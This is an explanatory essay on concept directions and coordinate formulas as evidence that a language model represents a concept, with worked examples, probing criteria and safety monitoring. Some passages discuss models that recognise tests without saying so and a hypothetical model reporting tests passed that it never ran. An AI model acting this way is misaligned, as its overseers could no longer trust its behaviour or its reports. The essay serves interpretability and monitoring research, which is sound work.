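# Concept directions and coordinate magnitudes as evidence that a language model represents a concept

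## Concept directions, coordinates and the inference drawn from them

A concept direction is a list of numbers that researchers extract from the internal workings of a language model and name after a concept, such as fear, deception or being under test. While the model processes text, they can compute a coordinate, which measures how much of that direction the model's internal state contains. Many researchers take a large coordinate as a sign that the model is representing the concept at that moment, whether or not the concept appears in its output. Developers rely on this inference in safety work. For example, in its April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a direction for "evaluation awareness" to help find audit transcripts in which the model seemed to take the scenario for a test without saying so.

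### Tokens, layers and activation vectors

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, then passes the lists through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes an update from the lists at that position and earlier ones, and adds it to the list at that position. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), following a 2021 account by Elhage and colleagues, describes it as a shared channel that the parts of every layer read from and write to. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the total into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

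The total at one layer and one token position is an activation vector. If the lists had only two entries, a token might start as (1, 0), the first layer might add (2, 1) and the second (1, 1), and the activation vector after the second layer would be (4, 2). Real activation vectors have thousands of entries. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call them "opaque to a human reader". Concept directions are one attempt to extract information from them that people can understand.

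Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, one for how far right it is and one for how far up. Thousands of numbers fix a point in a space that nobody can draw but that follows the same arithmetic. A direction in that space is an arrow, which researchers usually scale to length 1 and call a unit direction. To find how far a point lies along it, they take the inner product. They multiply the first entries together, then the second entries, and so on, and add up the results. The inner product of (4, 2) with the unit direction (0, 1) is 4 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, the height of the point. With the unit direction (0.6, 0.8), it is 2.4 + 1.6 = 4. An activation vector at right angles to the direction gives 0, and one that points the opposite way gives a negative number. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares directions to sliders. A single activation vector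 has a position on thousands of sliders at once, and each new input moves many of them.

### Where the directions come from

Most concept directions come from one of four methods. Difference of means takes the average activation vector over texts where the concept is present and subtracts the average over texts where it is absent. A probe is a classifier trained on labelled activation vectors to predict whether the concept is present, and its weights, one for each entry of the vector, form a direction. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct activation vectors from a few directions in a large dictionary, and researchers then name each direction by looking at the texts that activate it. The Jacobian lens gives each vocabulary token a direction based on the average effect of activations on the model's current and later outputs. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it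 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

Difference of means can be calculated by hand. Suppose the concept is fear, and two frightening texts have activation vectors (2, 2) and (4, 0), while two calm texts have (0, 1) and (2, 1). The mean is (3, 1) for the frightening texts and (1, 1) for the calm ones. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives (2, 0), and dividing by its length, 2, gives the unit direction (1, 0). If a new text has activation vector (4, 2), its coordinate along this direction is 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 4.

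The 4 is meaningful only in comparison with the coordinates of the two averages, which are 3 for the frightening texts and 1 for the calm ones, with a midpoint of 2. The new state is on the fear side, past the average frightening text. If the researcher had skipped the scaling and used (2, 0), the same state would have scored 8 against a midpoint of 4. The score also does not depend on the state's second number, so a state of (4, −50) would score 4 as well. Individual texts can overlap even when the averages differ clearly, and here one of the frightening texts and one of the calm ones both score exactly 2.

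In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied much the same procedure at full scale to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should have become apparent. For each emotion, they averaged the results across its stories and subtracted the mean across all emotions. The resulting vectors sometimes responded to content unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions along which its activations varied most (enough of them to cover half the variance), and removed each emotion vector's components along those directions. Their broad findings held without this step. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*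 (2026) repeats the procedure on open models with only nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral stories.

What goes on the "without" side of the subtraction is a choice, and it shapes the direction. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) works with eight emotions and subtracts from each the mean of the other seven, where Sofroniew and colleagues subtract a mean across emotions. This sounds like a different method, but with $n$ equally weighted emotions that include the target, the two subtractions are proportional:

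$$\mathbf{u}_e - \bar{\mathbf{u}}_{\text{all}} = \frac{n-1}{n}\left(\mathbf{u}_e - \bar{\mathbf{u}}_{\text{others}}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_e$ is the mean activation vector for emotion $e$, and the barred terms are the mean over all the emotions and the mean over the others. So both subtractions give the same direction, and only the vector's length changes. Both also compare an emotion with other emotions. A fear vector built this way captures what distinguishes fear from emotions in general, and anything common to all emotional writing cancels out. If a researcher subtracted the mean over weather reports instead, the vector would also contain what emotional stories have in common. Anthropic used a narrow contrast for its evaluation-awareness direction, comparing prompts that framed a situation as a test with prompts that described the same situation without the framing.

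### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that one direction could capture a concept is older than today's models. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its prominence to work on word vectors by Mikolov and colleagues in 2013. In those early networks, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equaled "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction separated male words from female ones. The pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on an early analogy test but below 30% on a larger one.

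The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to whole networks. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, describe it as the idea that models represent high-level concepts linearly, as directions in a representation space. If so, a researcher might measure a concept by computing its direction, or control behaviour by intervening along it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) gives the form relevant to measurement, in which the inner product of the activation vector with a unit direction rises or falls steadily with the presence of the property.

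Whether the linear representation hypothesis is true depends on which version is meant. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is really a family of hypotheses. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all of them are. The strictest form, that every feature is a direction, has known counterexamples. Lee and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which models arrange the days of the week around a circle, so no single coordinate increases steadily from Monday to Sunday. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a feature that is not a direction only shows that the claim does not cover that feature.

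Reading a coordinate for fear requires only a local claim about linearity, not that every concept be linear. According to Lee and colleagues, a testable claim has to name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. To show why the feature matters, they cite a small network that Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023, which had learned from move sequences of the board game Othello. The network represented the board linearly, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than the black and white that the researchers had tried first. Linear probes that sorted the stones by color were 62–75% accurate, while those that sorted them into "mine" and "yours" were 99% accurate.

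If the hypothesis holds for a concept, then some direction tracks that concept. But difference of means may have found a different direction, and things other than the concept may also raise the coordinate.

### The inference as an argument

The step from "this state has a large coordinate along the fear direction" to "the model is representing fear" therefore needs four further premises.

1. The formula recovers this concept's own contribution to the activation vector, and not its overlap with other concepts.
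2. The direction stands for the named concept, and not for something that accompanies it.
3. The value exceeds what occurs when the concept is absent.
4. The model uses what the coordinate measures.

Overlap between directions can be a problem even in two dimensions. If a model's state moves from the calm average, (1, 1), to (4, 2), fear may have added (3, 0) and something irrelevant (0, 1). Or there may have been no fear, and anger, which happens to shift the state by (3, 1), may account for the whole move. The coordinate along (1, 0) is 4 in both cases. Directions found in real models also overlap. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic compared a sparse-autoencoder feature for "unsafe and risky code" with its emotion vectors and found that the closest matches were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity (the inner product of two unit directions) of 0.13. Even with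 this small overlap, ten units along one such direction would add 1.3 to the coordinate along the other.

Even without such overlap, a direction can be given the wrong name. Frightening stories contain frightening words, so the average over them may capture vocabulary more than fear. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this with static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the context. Averages of these vectors reproduced the evidence that emotion concepts can be decoded, even from stories whose writer was told not to name the emotion. The paper tested the protocol, not Claude's own activations. However, Sofroniew and colleagues varied only the dose in a prompt about taking Tylenol for back pain, from safe to dangerous, and the emotion readings changed with it. Because the wording stayed almost the same, vocabulary is a much less natural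 explanation for that result.

It is also unclear what counts as a large coordinate. Every direction, even a random one, has some inner product with every activation vector, so *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* includes random directions for comparison throughout. A concept's coordinate can also be high on prompts that don't express the concept. When Sofroniew and colleagues tried twelve emotional prompts, including ones about a break-in and a stolen promotion, all twelve activated the "loving" vector. They connect this with the model's tendency to answer with empathy, which is plausible, but it means that a raised "loving" coordinate does not identify loving prompts. Percentile cut-offs have a related weakness, because any collection of transcripts has a top 5%, even one with no evaluation awareness. The transcripts that Anthropic presented as examples of unspoken evaluation awareness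 were among the top 5% on its direction. Anthropic called the direction "somewhat noisy" and gave more weight to cases also flagged by a second readout, which turns activation vectors into sentences. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used sentences of this kind to analyse the model's internals.

The argument needs its fourth premise only on stronger readings of "represented". If the word means only that the state carries information about fear that an outside observer could read off, the first three premises are enough. If it means that the model itself uses the concept, the fourth is needed as well. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and point out that a successful probe establishes only formation. Evidence of use has to come from intervening on the model. Sofroniew and colleagues did this by adding emotion vectors to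 the activations while the model considered various activities, then having it choose between them. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's Elo score, a rating computed from pairwise choices, by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. These directions can clearly change the model's choices, although the added vectors were large, at half the length of a typical activation vector.

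Safety auditors have begun to use the same distinction in their scoring. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the ten-point scale from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A transcript scores between 2 and 5 if the evidence from the internal readouts is weak, or if the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does. It scores 6 or more if the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice, and 43% of the audit transcripts scored at least 6 for evaluation awareness. However, a judge assigns the score by assessing the readouts, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

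## What it takes for a concept to be represented

The sentence "the model represents deception" can mean at least four things:

1. The activation vector carries information about deception, so anyone who knew the vector would be less uncertain whether deception was present.
2. A linear readout, such as an inner product with a threshold, can recover that information.
3. Later layers use the information when they produce the output.
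4. The vector can be wrong about deception. It then has deception as its content, where a mere correlate could be neither right nor wrong.

Evidence for one of these is often no evidence for the next. Information in particular is easy to find, because the model computes each activation vector from the text, and the vector holds traces of almost everything the text contains. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) showed that, under a mild assumption, a model's context-sensitive word vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence.

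Information can be present in a signal without being linearly decodable. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view, though the brain has to process them much further before a linear readout could recover it. Information can also be easy to decode but irrelevant, as when a rat's brain state reflects the texture of the maze walls while the rat is looking for food. The paper sorts the uses of "representation" across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science into three levels: information, usable information, and information in use.

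### A definition that names its setting

Lee and colleagues turn their requirements for a testable claim into a formal definition, with $M$ for the model, $l$ for the location in it, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of inputs and $f$ for the feature. Specifying the feature means giving the possible labels, a rule $y_f(x)$ for the right label of each input $x$, a loss $\ell_f$ that scores mistakes, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The feature is linearly represented if there are weights $W$ and a constant $b$ such that

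$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ell_f\left(W\,\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)+b,\;y_f(x)\right)\right]\le\varepsilon$$

where $\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation vector. In words, some linear readout has an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ on this kind of text. That is the test for formation. For use, a specified change to the activation vector must produce the corresponding change in the model's output.

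If each mistake counts as one point, a tolerance of 0.05 requires 95% accuracy. A readout that is 90% accurate fails at that tolerance but passes at 0.1, so researchers who choose different tolerances can disagree about whether a representation exists even when they agree on every measurement. The tolerance also has to suit the base rate. If only 1% of the texts involve deception, a readout with $W=0$ that always answers "no" is 99% accurate, and it satisfies the formula at 0.05 without using the activation vector.

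The definition accepts any linear readout of the concept, so the failure of one direction does not refute the claim that the model represents it. When a readout disagrees with the correct label, the definition does not determine whether the error is in the model's state or in the readout.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes error part of the account. Her criteria apply to a model performing some task:

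- **Information:** the activation vectors, taken across the task's inputs, bear information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an individual activation vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She presents these as building blocks that many philosophers already accept, not as a new theory. The information criterion belongs to a tradition in which smoke carries information about fire and thermometers carry information about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that for Fred Dretske, a philosopher in that tradition, carrying information is factive, meaning that a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. If representing were only carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible.

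Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, varitel semantics, allows for representations that are wrong. As Harding describes it, a state represents a condition when its correlation with that condition helps explain how the system performs a task that selection or learning has made stable. A state is incorrect when it leads the rest of the system to treat an input as having a property that the input lacks.

Harding measures information statistically, across many inputs, so the overall pattern can be informative while a single vector is wrong. The quantity is mutual information,

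$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label $Z$ and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation vector $h$ is known. A probe's expected loss is never below $H(Z\mid h)$, so subtracting the loss from $H(Z)$ gives a minimum for the information present. If half the texts are deceptive, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits. A loss of 1 bit gives a minimum of zero, which does not show that the information is absent. This measure also deals with the rare-deception problem. With 1% deceptive texts, $H(Z)$ is only 0.08 bits, and a probe that gives every text a 1% chance of deception has a loss of 0.08 bits and so demonstrates no information.

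For a single activation vector, her measure is how certain the probe's prediction is, whether or not it is right. A linear probe with two labels turns its score $s$ into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A score of 5 gives a 99.3% probability of deception, even if the text contains none. A large score along the probe's direction therefore shows only that the prediction is confident.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher alters the activation vector so that every plausible probe for that property becomes less certain while the readings for other properties stay nearly unchanged, then checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If removing information about grammatical number moves these to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead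 switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, the intervention has changed the verb's tense without affecting the choice between singular and plural.

To test for misrepresentation, a researcher does the reverse, moving the reading towards the true label and checking whether the output improves. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If pushing the state towards "noun" makes BERT rate the sentence as more grammatical, this supports the suspicion.

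These verdicts hold only for the task that the researcher has chosen. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that this gives up too much generality. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just how they make one trip. Yetman proposes four conditions that together suffice for representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. However, an experiment on Claude supports naming the task in the claim. *J-Space* (2026) reports that after researchers swapped the model's internal representation of Spanish for French, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in Spanish. Knowing only that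 the state represents Spanish would not have allowed someone to predict that difference.

### A copy that nothing reads

Suppose a model's activation vector is (1, 1) for deceptive text and (−1, −1) for honest text, and later layers use only the first number. The coordinate along the direction (0, 1), which is the second number, separates the two kinds of text perfectly, but setting it to zero doesn't change the output.

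Under the definition from Lee and colleagues, the representation has formed, and whether the model uses it depends on which number the researcher changes. Harding's test has to remove the information for every plausible probe, so it erases both numbers. The output then gets worse, so the activation vector as a whole counts as representing deception. That conclusion is reasonable for the vector but would be wrong for the direction (0, 1). Difference of means would not reveal the error, because it gives a direction of (0.71, 0.71), an equal mixture of the copy that affects the output and the one that doesn't.

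An early post by Fabien, written at SaferAI about the model GPT-J, sets a stricter condition for a single direction. The part of the activation vector along the direction must contain only information about the concept, and the remainder must contain none. Neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) meets this condition, because in each case the remainder still contains a complete copy of that information. Fabien also gives a weaker version that concerns only the network's output, which (1, 0) meets.

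### A toy gun

Suppose researchers learn a "weapon" direction from stories with and without weapons, and the coordinate along it is high for a story in which a child waves a toy gun. The model may have misrepresented the toy as a weapon. Or the state may represent something broader, such as gun-like objects, in which case it is correct and the researchers have mislabeled the direction.

This is the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a state's content is whatever it correlates with, then any apparent error can count as correctly detecting a wider category, here "gun or toy gun". Baker and colleagues describe the same problem using the example of people who see faces in electrical outlets. If the brain's face area responded the same way to faces and outlets, its activity would carry information about "face or outlet".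 To call the response to an outlet an error, a researcher has to assume either that the area's function is to detect faces or that the rest of the brain can read its activity only in some limited way.

Teleosemantic theories base the assumption on history, taking a state to represent what systems of its kind evolved to use it for. Language models did not evolve, but *The Concept of Representation in ML* notes that the relevant functions need not depend solely on biological evolution and depend partly on the later systems that use the state. Researchers can examine those systems in a language model. If the model advises the parents to call the police, and lowering the weapon coordinate makes its advice sensible, then it probably mistook the toy for a weapon. If it describes an ordinary party while the coordinate stays high, the error is more likely to be in the label, unless the coordinate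 is another copy that no later part of the model uses.

Yetman would drop misrepresentation from the criteria. A map that is accurate only about highways serves a highway driver as well as a perfect map would, and an accurate map consistently sends someone the wrong way if they read it upside down. Yetman is right that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. But someone auditing a model needs to know whether a surprising coordinate comes from the model's mistake or a wrong label. Yetman's four conditions do not settle that, because behaviour related to guns and behaviour related to gun-like objects can be the same on every example tried so far.

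### A correlation that holds only in the test set

The third case comes from real experiments. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) revisits probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023 to distinguish true statements from false ones. The training data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to 40–60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

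A probe that responded only to familiar pairings, such as Paris with France, would fail in a similar way. It would be right about the plain statements and wrong about their negations, so it would be 50% accurate on an equal mixture. The drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the probes had learned only such pairings or something else.

Lee and colleagues hold that "truth is linearly represented" can be correct for a distribution without negations and incorrect for one with them, so the claim should specify the distribution. This case is a bigger problem for Harding's information criterion. Shea requires that a correlation hold for a single reason and not by coincidence, and Harding treats a probe's success on unseen inputs as evidence that it does. But those inputs come from the same task as the training inputs, so the probe would also succeed if the correlation were a coincidence that held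 throughout the dataset.

Accuracy is not enough to make a representation belief-like, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the readout is right about statements on which the model should have true beliefs. Researchers can check this only on settled facts, where "true" applies to the same statements as rival concepts such as "true and believed by most Westerners".

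*Coherence* means that the readings fit together logically. A readout that tracks familiar pairings might give a probability of 0.9 both to "Paris is the capital of France" and to its negation, though the two should add up to 1. Checking coherence doesn't require knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

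*Uniformity* means that the same readout works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against it from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that the direction for truth seemed to differ between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities.

A model *uses* a representation if it relies on it as one relies on a belief. If researchers shift the model's internal state towards representing "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, a model that was using that representation might recommend a newspaper for the rain. Belief is harder to test this way than grammar, because a model can use the same true belief to inform or to deceive. Misrepresentation needs no separate standard, since anything that represents truth can assign a statement the wrong truth value.

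### Concepts and attitudes

Belief is an attitude towards a proposition, so it takes more than having a concept in mind. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that safety work needs to identify both propositions and attitudes. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even when the proposition is known, the model might believe it, want it to be true or suppose it for the sake of argument. Believing that a war has broken out is very different from having war as a goal.

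A high coordinate for "deception" is ambiguous in the same way. The table lists four possible explanations and, for each one, a change to the situation that should lower the coordinate if that explanation is right.

| What the state may reflect | Example | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| A word in the prompt | The user asks for a synonym of "deception" | Ask about a different word |
| A character | The model summarises a play whose villain lies | Make the villain honest |
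| A suspicion about the user | Someone claims to be a bank employee and asks for a customer's password | Add convincing proof of identity |
| A plan | The model is about to report that software tests passed when it never ran them | Have it run the tests, and let them pass |

The concept is active in every row, but only the plan is direct evidence of misconduct by the model. A coordinate is a single number and does not show who is deceiving whom. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by comparing texts in which the model lies with texts in which it discusses lying in similar words, so that the shared concept largely cancels out. They would then have to test the resulting direction, because it too could track something that merely accompanies lying.

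When Chalmers surveyed the field in January 2025, he found little work on attitudes other than belief and knowledge. He also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from standing attitudes, which it would encode in its weights. A coordinate could at most reveal an active attitude, so a goal that the model holds but is not currently acting on might not appear in the activation vector.

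### How much to require

For some purposes, information is enough. A monitor that flags transcripts for human review needs only a signal that correlates with deception, so the unread copy would work. Requiring proof that the model uses the information would rule out reliable signals. Baker and colleagues stress that none of their three levels is more correct than the others, and that each suits different research.

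But a monitor that relies on correlation alone can be trusted only to the extent that the texts it is used on resemble the texts it was tested on, and the negation result shows how badly it can perform when they differ. If the model doesn't use a copy of the information, further training could also erase that copy without hurting the model's performance, whereas erasing information the model relies on would usually hurt performance somewhat.

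Yetman argues that a stricter standard is needed because, if every internal state between input and output counts as a representation, saying that a model has representations is trivial and explains nothing. Baker and colleagues observe that if carrying information were enough, a person's heart rate would represent their anxiety. Anyone who wants to explain a model's behaviour by what it represents, or to change that behaviour by removing a representation, needs evidence that the model uses the representation.

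According to Harding, the evidence needed depends on what the researcher wants to explain. None of her criteria is enough to show that a model planned to deceive its user. The coordinate could be accurate, and the model could be using what it measures, even if the model was only representing that the user might be lying.

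## Why the same state gives different coordinates under different formulas

Researchers compute coordinates with several formulas, and one formula can indicate that a concept is present while another indicates that it is absent. Premise 1 requires the formula to recover the concept's own contribution to the activation vector, without overlap from other concepts. The inner product with a unit direction does this only in special cases.

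Suppose fear shifts a model's activation vector along $a$ = (1, 0) and anger shifts it along $b$ = (0.6, 0.8), starting from a neutral state of (0, 0). Both directions have length 1, and their inner product is 0.6. When the model reads an angry text with no fear in it, its state is $h = 5b$ = (3, 4). The inner product of $h$ with $a$ gives a fear coordinate of 3, although fear contributed nothing to $h$.

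### Four formulas

The *raw inner product*, $d\cdot h$, uses a direction $d$ at whatever length the researcher stored it. *Projection onto a unit vector* divides by that length, $d\cdot h/\lVert d\rVert$, so the result no longer depends on it. *Cosine similarity* also divides by the length of the state:

$$\cos(a,h)=\frac{a\cdot h}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}=\frac{3}{1\times 5}=0.6$$

Cosine similarity therefore compares directions and leaves out strength. A text twice as angry, with state (6, 8), has a projection of 6 onto the fear direction but still a cosine of 0.6. This can be an advantage because, in most current transformers, each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before using it, so a longer activation vector is not necessarily a stronger signal.

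All three formulas give fear a positive score, because all three count anger's overlap with the fear direction. *Joint coordinates* avoid this by fitting several directions at once. The researcher looks for the amounts $x$ of fear and $y$ of anger that bring $xa + yb$ as close as possible to $h$ in squared distance, which is the method of least squares. The best amounts satisfy

$$x+0.6y=3,\qquad 0.6x+y=5$$

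where 3 and 5 are the inner products of $h$ with $a$ and $b$, and 0.6 is the overlap between the two directions. The solution is $x=0$ and $y=5$, which are the amounts that made up the state. For a state with 2 units of fear and 5 of anger, (5, 4), the projection onto $a$ is 5, while the joint coordinates are (2, 5). If $a$ and $b$ were perpendicular, the 0.6 terms would vanish and the projections would already be the joint coordinates.

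Joint coordinates depend on which directions the researcher includes. Leaving out anger brings the fear coordinate back to 3. Adding a third direction, $c$ = (0, 1), makes the coordinates ambiguous, because the state is exactly $5b$ but also exactly $3a + 4c$, and least squares gives no reason to prefer either. The same ambiguity arises whenever there are more directions than dimensions, as under superposition. Sparse autoencoders deal with it by favouring solutions with few active entries. Near-synonyms can also make the coordinates sensitive to small errors. If the directions for "afraid" and "scared" had an overlap of 0.995, an error of 0.1 in the state could raise one coordinate and lower the other by about 1 each.

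### Encoding and decoding directions

A single inner product can match the joint fit if the researcher uses a different direction. For fear, that direction is (1, −0.75). Its inner product with $a$ is 1 and with $b$ is 0, so its inner product with any mixture of the two equals the amount of fear in the mixture. For $h$, the result is 3 − 3 = 0. For anger, the direction is (0, 1.25), and its inner product with $h$ is 5.

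Fear therefore has two directions. Its encoding direction, (1, 0), is the shift fear produces in the activation vector. Its decoding direction is (1, −0.75), and the inner product of this direction with the state gives the amount of fear. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses these terms for vision networks. It treats a state as the sum of a signal, whose size depends on the concept, and a distractor, whose size does not. In this example, fear is the signal and anger is the distractor.

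Only anger affects the second entry of the state, so subtracting three quarters of that entry removes exactly what anger added to the first. The −0.75 does not mean that fear lowered the second entry.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) described this misreading as widespread in brain research, where scientists train classifiers on recordings from many sensors and take large weights as a sign that a sensor picks up the brain process they are studying. In the paper's simplest example, one sensor records the signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1), so the sensor without the signal gets a weight of the same size as the sensor with it.

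In another example, two experimental conditions differ only in the first channel, but the optimal classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight as the first. The noise in the two channels is correlated, so the second channel helps cancel noise in the first. Alone, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and the second has 0.04, while the weighted combination reaches 0.92. Because a channel can get a large weight without differing between conditions, a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

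To convert between the two kinds of direction, a researcher needs the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each entry of the activation vector varies across texts and how each pair of entries varies together. For a single concept, Haufe and colleagues proved that the encoding direction $e$ is proportional to the covariance matrix times the decoding direction $w$. The inverse matrix converts the other way:

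$$e\propto\Sigma w,\qquad w\propto\Sigma^{-1}e$$

If the amounts of fear and anger vary independently, each with variance 1, the example gives

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.75\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two directions coincide if the entries of the activation vector are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues note that real brain recordings are rarely uncorrelated.

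The single-concept formula adds part of the direction of any concept that tends to occur with fear. If the amounts of fear and anger had a covariance of 0.5, it would return (1.3, 0.4), which is fear's direction plus half of anger's. A more general formula in the same paper corrects for this, but it requires decoding directions for both concepts and the covariance between their amounts. The result also depends on the quality of the classifier. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial for neuroscientists, warns that a classifier with low accuracy probably has poor weights, so researchers should be cautious about any encoding direction they derive from it.

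Difference of means estimates an encoding direction because it measures how the average state shifts with the concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between encoding and decoding to neural networks in this way. Taking the inner product of a state with a difference of means therefore uses an encoding direction for decoding. This calculation gave 3 for $h$.

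Sofroniew and colleagues partly corrected for this by removing from each emotion vector the directions along which neutral transcripts varied most. If neutral texts in the example varied mainly along $b$, the same step would remove $a$'s component along $b$ and leave $a - 0.6b$ = (0.64, −0.48), which points in the same direction as the decoding vector and is 0.64 times as long. Their broad findings held without the correction, so overlap with the main variation in neutral text probably does not explain them. Overlap between emotions is a separate matter, because emotionally neutral transcripts would show little of it.

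Training a probe does not guarantee the right decoding direction either, because the probe can correct only for variation in its training data. Suppose each entry of the state also has independent noise with variance 1, and a researcher computes the best linear classifier for fear from three datasets that differ only in how much anger varies. If the researcher scales each classifier so that one unit of fear scores 1, they score the purely angry state $h$ as follows:

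| Variance of anger in the training texts | Direction the classifier learns | Fear score for $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 1 | (1, −0.29) | 1.83 |
| 9 | (1, −0.64) | 0.44 |

If anger doesn't vary in the training texts, the classifier has no effect of anger to cancel, so its direction is the encoding direction. The classifier would perform well on similar texts but misclassify anger as fear in new texts where anger varies.

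### An inner product for the final layer

The covariance matrix in these formulas comes from a sample of texts. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) looked instead for a geometry in the model's vocabulary. They studied the last layer, where the model takes the inner product of its state $\lambda$ with a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each token $y$. The token's probability is proportional to $\exp(\lambda\cdot\gamma(y))$.

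A concept such as male-to-female then has one direction among the token vectors and another among the states. The token-vector direction is the one shared by differences such as "queen" minus "king". Park and colleagues proved that its inner product with the state gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king", up to a positive factor, so it is a decoding direction. The state direction is an encoding direction: moving the state along it makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting unrelated choices, such as that between French and English.

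Training does not determine the angles between directions of either kind. Doubling the first entry of every state and halving the first entry of every token vector would preserve all the inner products between states and token vectors, and therefore every prediction, but it would change the angles between token vectors. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect the ordinary inner product between two concept directions to be meaningful.

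They therefore choose a different one, the causal inner product, by requiring concepts that can vary freely of each other to be perpendicular. Gender and language qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not, because a word cannot make both changes at once. If knowing one such concept's value for a random vocabulary word also reveals nothing about the other's, one inner product that meets the requirement is

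$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the token vectors, with every token counted equally. Multiplying a concept's token direction by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ turns it into the matching state direction. This is the same kind of conversion that Haufe and colleagues use, but the covariance is that of the vocabulary. If $\Sigma^{-1}$ from the fear and anger example takes the place of $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$, the new inner product of $a$ with $b$ is 0, and $h$ scores 0 with $a$ and 5 with $b$.

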